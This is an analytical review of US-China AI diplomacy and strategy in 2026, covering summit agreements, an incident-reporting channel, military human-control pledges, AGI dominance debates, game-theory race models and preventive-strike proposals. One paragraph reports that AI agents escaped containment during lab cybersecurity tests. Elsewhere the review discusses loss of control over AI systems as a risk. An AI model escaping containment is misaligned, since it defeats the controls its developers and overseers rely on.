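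Officials became more interested in talks just before the Beijing summit. According to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the release of Mythos, a powerful model from Anthropic, alarmed both governments, and their officials quietly discussed reviving talks on an emergency channel. Someone who had urged the incoming Trump team to continue an earlier dialogue recalled that it had not seemed particularly interested. At the summit, Trump and Xi discussed AI and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks, according to Stokes's report on AGI (CNAS, 2026).

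Chen (2026), in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, reported plans for September talks led on the American side by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the first official talks devoted only to AI since Trump returned to office. Trump and Xi met at the White House on 24 September. They established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on the technology's risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence", so the dialogue is not limited to systems beyond human ability.

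The two governments also agreed to speed up their work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). This is close to what Stokes and Remler asked for, though it is not specific to AI.

Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report through the incident channel or what each side would tell the other.

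Ben Hayum of CNAS writes that in summer 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta each disclosed that AI agents had escaped containment during cybersecurity tests. If such an agent reached computers in China, a quick call from Washington might stop Beijing from treating it as an American attack, but if the agent never left the company's network, a call would mainly reveal a weakness to a rival. Without an agreed threshold for reporting, officials would have to decide what to report during the incident, and each side might read the other's silence as concealment.

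Progress may be slow even if leaders endorse talks. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that their endorsement "produces a channel rather than a process" unless government agencies can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise action. On that view, the US Treasury seems an odd choice to lead the talks. It is well placed to connect AI to the trade negotiations, but it does not test AI models or command military forces.

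Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). An alert channel is compatible with that position because it does not limit what American companies may build.

Bessent described a somewhat broader agenda in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command. The exchange on testing would resemble the one Brookings recommends if technical specialists attended and kept meeting.

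### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the Commerce Department announced its new chip restrictions. This is modest evidence that Washington can tighten controls and keep talking. Bessent said the next day that competition over AI would not affect what the leaders had agreed about its military use.

The terms of Trump and Xi's agreement are less certain. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent said humans should always take part in "any military decisions" AI makes. In the same sentence he said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and he later spoke only of a "major military operation".

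A rule covering any military decision would apply even to a drone ship choosing its course, and would require both militaries to change how they use autonomous systems. A rule covering only major operations would require much less change, since few commanders would let software start a war on its own. It would also leave out the collisions and misdirected cyberattacks that worry Stokes and Remler, because these may begin as minor events.

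The Chinese account is vaguer. In *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, Xi calls on the two countries to coordinate against the security risks of AI and to make sure that AI "always remains under human control". The article does not mention an agreement on military decisions. Xi may well have accepted one in private, but China could easily disown a promise that only the American side has described.

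*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that, more than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the understanding would work. The leaders have taken up conventional as well as nuclear weapons, as Stokes and Remler recommended, but have not yet shown that experts are working out the details.

Trump and Xi plan to hold their fourth meeting of 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. AsiaOne's report suggests they will mainly discuss tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce.

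## Where the analysts disagree and what the evidence shows

Much of the argument over whether to work only with allies or engage China depends on how large and lasting an advantage analysts expect AGI to give the first country that builds it. If that country would dominate the world for generations, the United States should accept a lot of risk and expense to build AGI before China does, but if the advantage would be small or brief, a war or a serious accident would be worse than finishing second.

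### Would the first country to reach AGI stay ahead?

SCSP bases its promise of a century of dominance on an analogy with the machine age, electrification and digitisation. It argues that the United States led all three, and that AGI is the next technology that will shape whole economies. The earlier technologies made America rich, but they also spread. The Soviet Union electrified and industrialised too, and remained a rival superpower for four decades.

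In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Stokes assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, but does not expect it to bring dominance automatically. A state would have to turn AGI into wealth, power and influence, which would require AGI to perform specific valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives. Stokes thinks this conversion could sometimes prove unworkable.

If an American AGI designed an excellent military drone in an afternoon, the United States would still need factories, materials and trained units to make use of it. China, which by SCSP's figures generated about twice as much electricity as the United States in 2022, might build more of the drones once it had a similar design. But an AGI that was best at breaking into computer networks would need far fewer of these resources to be militarily useful, so the size of the advantage depends partly on what AGI does well first.

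Stokes describes five ways AGI could shift power between the United States and China: economic growth, control over information, new military capabilities, loss of control over AI systems, and political effects. Loss of control could easily leave the first country to build AGI worse off, as could political upheaval if AGI put many of its people out of work.

The strongest military argument against lasting dominance comes from James Fearon's essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume that RAND produced with Perry World House, a global policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania. He argues that AGI would not let a country disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival in a first strike, or defend itself perfectly against a nuclear attack.

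To disarm China, the United States would have to find and disable almost all Chinese nuclear weapons at about the same time. American commanders could not test such an attack under real conditions. China could use decoys, move its forces at random, disconnect key computers from outside networks or find other ways to deliver its weapons. So even a country with a huge lead in wealth and conventional forces could not safely invade China.

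This limits what dominance could mean but does not rule it out. China could keep its nuclear deterrent and still lose export markets, influence and a conventional war beyond its borders. Fearon worries less about great-power war than about individuals and small groups using AGI to build weapons of mass destruction or turn a society against itself.

AGI does not exist yet, so the closest evidence is the gap between today's American and Chinese models, which is a matter of months. For such a lead to last a century, AGI would have to speed up research or economic growth so much that the follower never caught up. Egan's argument that compute advantages compound makes this possibility worth taking seriously. But SCSP does not estimate how fast this would happen, and its forecast is much more confident than the evidence supports.

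### Is China trying to get there first?

Stokes considers four interpretations, or "lenses", of Chinese policy and concludes that the truth is probably a "messy and still-developing mix" of all four. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it does not guide China's AI community as it does Silicon Valley, and Stokes thinks it might never.

SCSP sees a more deliberate national effort. Besides the two Beijing institutes, it cites Xi's aim of leading the world in AI by 2030 and analysts' estimates that China has pledged well over $100 billion to its chip industry since the mid-2010s. But SCSP's source for the 2030 aim is a 2017 plan for AI in general, and China would want its own chip industry regardless of AGI.

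SCSP also complains that the United States has no explicitly named national AGI programme. Some American companies were plainly racing to build AGI without one, so government programmes may be a poor guide to what either country's developers are trying to build.

Specialists on China also disagree about whether its government is pursuing AGI. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers do not have AGI as their goal and want to use AI as a powerful general-purpose technology (Chan, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, 2026). The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* argues the opposite, reporting that Beijing and several provinces had built AGI into local initiatives since 2020 and that the national AI+ plan of August 2025 contains "AGI-linked targets".

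Transformer reports that the same plan does not mention AGI. Both descriptions could be accurate if Jamestown counts targets for adopting AI as steps towards AGI, but the plan would then be evidence only for readers who accept that interpretation. *PLA Daily translation reflections on warfare brought by AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the plan as mainly an effort to spread AI through the economy and reports that most experts do not think China is pursuing AGI.

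Jamestown reasonably responds that Chinese leaders treat breakthroughs and widespread adoption as mutually reinforcing. Heavy spending on adoption, such as putting AI into factories, therefore does not settle whether China is also working towards AGI.

China may also be taking a route to AGI that Americans are not watching closely. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a nationwide move towards AI that works through robots, drones and vehicles, which its supporters see as a path to AGI. American companies mostly expect to reach AGI with large language models. Stokes mentions China's progress in robotics as a possible source of a surprise breakthrough. Americans might get little warning of one from the size of China's largest computing clusters.

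Panellists convened by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) cautioned against describing the competition as a simple or symmetric race, and their view fits the evidence best. Some Chinese laboratories and local governments want AGI, while the central government seems to care more about putting AI to use. Its priorities could change quickly, so Stokes's recommendation that the United States track the inputs to AGI as well as the performance of leading models is sensible. If Beijing suddenly brought most of the country's advanced chips under central control, that would be much better evidence of a race than the opening of another institute named for AGI.

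### Could the two countries keep an agreement?

Two RAND papers use game theory to examine whether rivals could cooperate. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) begins with a single-round game between the United States and China. Their economies grow most if both countries cooperate, but in equilibrium each sabotages the other.

The United States and China face a prisoner's dilemma. If China cooperates, the United States gains an edge by sabotaging it. If China chooses sabotage, the United States does better to sabotage China too than to be the only victim. China faces the same choice, so both choose sabotage and end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

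Root then adds the possibility of a wonder weapon, repeated rounds and pre-emptive strikes, each of which makes the competition less stable. A country that wrongly trusts the other side stands to lose more if a wonder weapon is possible, and the possibility of a strike gives each country a reason to move first.

The result for repeated rounds is more surprising, because the threat of punishment in later rounds often helps rivals cooperate. A likely explanation is that this threat is weak when one side hopes to win so decisively that its rival cannot punish it. Root finds a path to cooperation only after adding the cumulative risks of misuse, proliferation and systems that do not do what their developers intended. These risks could give both countries a reason to support nonproliferation.

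*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models a different choice, in which each country either develops AGI at a baseline pace or accelerates by putting less effort into reducing risk. In the model, exactly one country gets AGI first, and the other still benefits from adopting it later.

In a simplified model of the incentives, with invented numbers, AGI is worth 10 to the country that builds it first and 4 to the other. If both move at the same pace, each has an even chance of winning, so its expected payoff is 7. If only one accelerates, it is certain to win. But AGI built in a hurry is more dangerous, and both countries face that danger whoever builds it.

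| What the countries do | Payoffs if the danger costs each country 2 | Payoffs if it costs each country 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 7 each | 7 each |
| One accelerates | 8 for that country, 2 for the other | 6 for that country, 0 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 5 each | 3 each |

When the danger reduces payoffs by 2, each country does better by accelerating, whatever its rival does. It gets 8 instead of 7 if the rival holds back, and 5 instead of 2 if the rival accelerates. Both countries therefore accelerate and get 5, although both would have got 7 if they had held back.

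When the danger lowers the payoff by 4, a country that accelerates against a careful rival gets 6, compared with 7 if it stays careful too, so it has no reason to break an agreement. But if it expects the rival to accelerate, it should also accelerate, because it would get 3 instead of 0. Either mutual caution or a race can therefore last, depending on what each country expects the other to do.

In general, if the first prize is A, the second prize is B and the loss from the danger is C, accelerating against a careful rival is worthwhile only when C is less than (A − B)/2. In the example, that threshold is 3.

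This agrees with the main result of Abraham and colleagues, who found that countries tend to race when the first-mover advantage outweighs the perceived risks. When the perceived risks are greater, countries may still race, but cooperation becomes more stable.

The dispute over dominance also matters for diplomacy. An American president who believed SCSP would think finishing first was worth far more than finishing second, and would want to accelerate unless the danger were enormous. One who believed Stokes would see a smaller difference and could more easily keep an agreement. Talks could help a president who shared Stokes's view by making each country more confident that the other would hold back. They would do little for one who shared SCSP's view unless they also changed the president's estimate of the danger or of the value of finishing first.

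Sarah Kreps questions whether going faster is more dangerous. In the RAND and Perry World House volume, she argues that the greatest danger is a long period in which neither country knows how close the other is to AGI. A faster and more transparent race might shorten that period. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety and that the consequences will grow as their systems improve. Kreps's argument also depends on transparency, and a country in a close race has good reasons to hide what it is doing.

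Both models also have only two players, so they leave out an allied coalition. The model by Abraham and colleagues assumes that governments guide the pace of development, although private companies do most of the work in the United States. It also gives both countries the same information and the same view of the risks. If Beijing cares more about adopting AI than about being first, its real payoffs differ from Washington's. Such models can show which beliefs would lead countries to race, but not whether those beliefs are true.

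Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the RAND and Perry World House volume, look for an agreement that would require less trust. They think ordinary arms control would fail because civilian and military AI are often functionally identical. To tell them apart, inspectors would have to examine a country's military and commercial secrets.

One proposal is an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military systems recognisable. Its members might require distinct hardware, verifiable watermarks or particular safety protocols. Companies would have commercial reasons to join, since members could charge governments more, keep access to valuable markets and get state help with the cost of compliance.

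This could work fairly well for a drone, because an inspector might check for the required hardware without learning how the weapon chooses targets. It would work less well for cyberattacks. A model that finds flaws in a bank's software for the bank to fix could find the same flaws for an attacker, and an inspector couldn't tell the two uses apart by examining the hardware. The cartel would also do little to reduce the risk of war with China if only American allies joined, because Chinese military systems would remain unmarked.

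### What if China gets close?

Stokes divides the path to AGI into four phases. At first both countries are pursuing it, then one is about to reach it, then only one has it, and finally both have it. He warns that the phases could blur together if AGI arrives gradually or out of sight.

Timing is a serious problem for preventive action, meaning sabotage, cyberattack or military force to stop a rival before it acquires a capability. A president who wanted to stop China would have to act while it was close to AGI, and might not recognise that moment until it had passed.

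Stokes recommends an exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that he discusses infiltrating Chinese facilities and launching cyberattacks, which he thinks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". He also discusses bombing data centres, which he calls the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war, according to the French article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*. Some headlines blurred the difference between asking officials to study a strike and recommending one.

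At an event in September, Stokes said the Pentagon and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence would justify such measures. The panellists at the Federation of American Scientists suggested focusing on capabilities, such as whether a system can automate much of research and development or work by itself for long periods. These are more useful signs than standard test scores, but harder for a foreign intelligence agency to observe.

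A strike might not work even with good intelligence. Bombs could destroy chips and buildings, but China could keep copies of a model's weights elsewhere and run them on other chips. The United States might start a war and delay Chinese AGI only briefly.

SCSP wants the president to have options for attacking a rival's AGI systems, but only those the rival has turned into weapons against the United States, such as systems for making biological weapons, autonomous cyberattacks and propaganda aimed at Americans. This is a narrower trigger than China getting close to AGI. Even so, propaganda seems a weak reason to attack a nuclear power, and SCSP does not say how much force each threat would justify.

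Schmidt, who chairs SCSP, published *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025 with Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and the technology executive Alexandr Wang. The paper argues that states would sabotage any rival's bid for sole control of superintelligence, if necessary by attacking its data centres. It says the threat of sabotage, which it calls "mutual assured AI malfunction", could deter such bids. It also warns that an American Manhattan Project for AGI could provoke rivals, which is hard to reconcile with the Manhattan-style programmes that SCSP recommended the same year.

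Sabotage leads to a better outcome in their theory than in Root's model. They want the threat of sabotage to keep both countries from seeking dominance, whereas in Root's first game the countries carry out the sabotage and both lose. For the threat to work, each country must know which steps would provoke an attack and be able to see what the other is building, but a training run inside an ordinary data centre is much harder to identify than a missile silo.

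Critics think any strike would be far too dangerous. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington nonprofit, warned that it could start "a shooting war between two nuclear armed powers". The Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网) objected in *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026) that the CNAS report used a hypothetical technology to justify attacks on civilian infrastructure.

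Fearon's argument also weakens the case for a strike. If AGI would not let China disarm the United States, Washington has less reason to start a war over AGI. But, as Karl Mueller points out, fear of a disarming attack could lead to preventive action even if such an attack were technically impossible.

The United States is currently ahead, so the logic of preventive action gives China more reason to attack American data centres than America has to attack Chinese ones. Data centres are already military targets. In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. A coalition that puts large clusters in the Gulf would have to defend them.

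Stokes also recommends preparing to reverse engineer or steal China's AGI if China builds it first. This would be much less likely to start a war, and it would make particular sense if the first-mover advantage were small enough for a country to catch up. He acknowledges that for decades American intelligence agencies have not organised themselves to collect technological secrets.

Mueller considers how a country could avoid being attacked or sabotaged. It could protect or hide its facilities, threaten to retaliate, or reassure its rival by sharing information or technology. Threats of retaliation are weak against covert sabotage, because the victim may not know who did it. Hiding facilities makes them harder to attack but leaves the rival unsure what they contain.

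He and a RAND colleague later developed the idea of protection into a broader strategy. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons as those weapons change, rather than aim to win the race or try to slow progress. They were inspired by the Cold War, when the superpowers found ways to make their nuclear rivalry more stable. For example, a country whose nuclear force could survive a first strike had less reason to fire early in a crisis.

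One possible precaution is to spread important AI work across several data centres, so that no single attack could stop it. Such precautions would benefit the United States whether AGI arrived in two years or twenty, and whether or not China was racing to build it. They would be less useful if a wonder weapon appeared faster than anyone could devise a defence, and they would not by themselves stop an American company from losing control of its own system.
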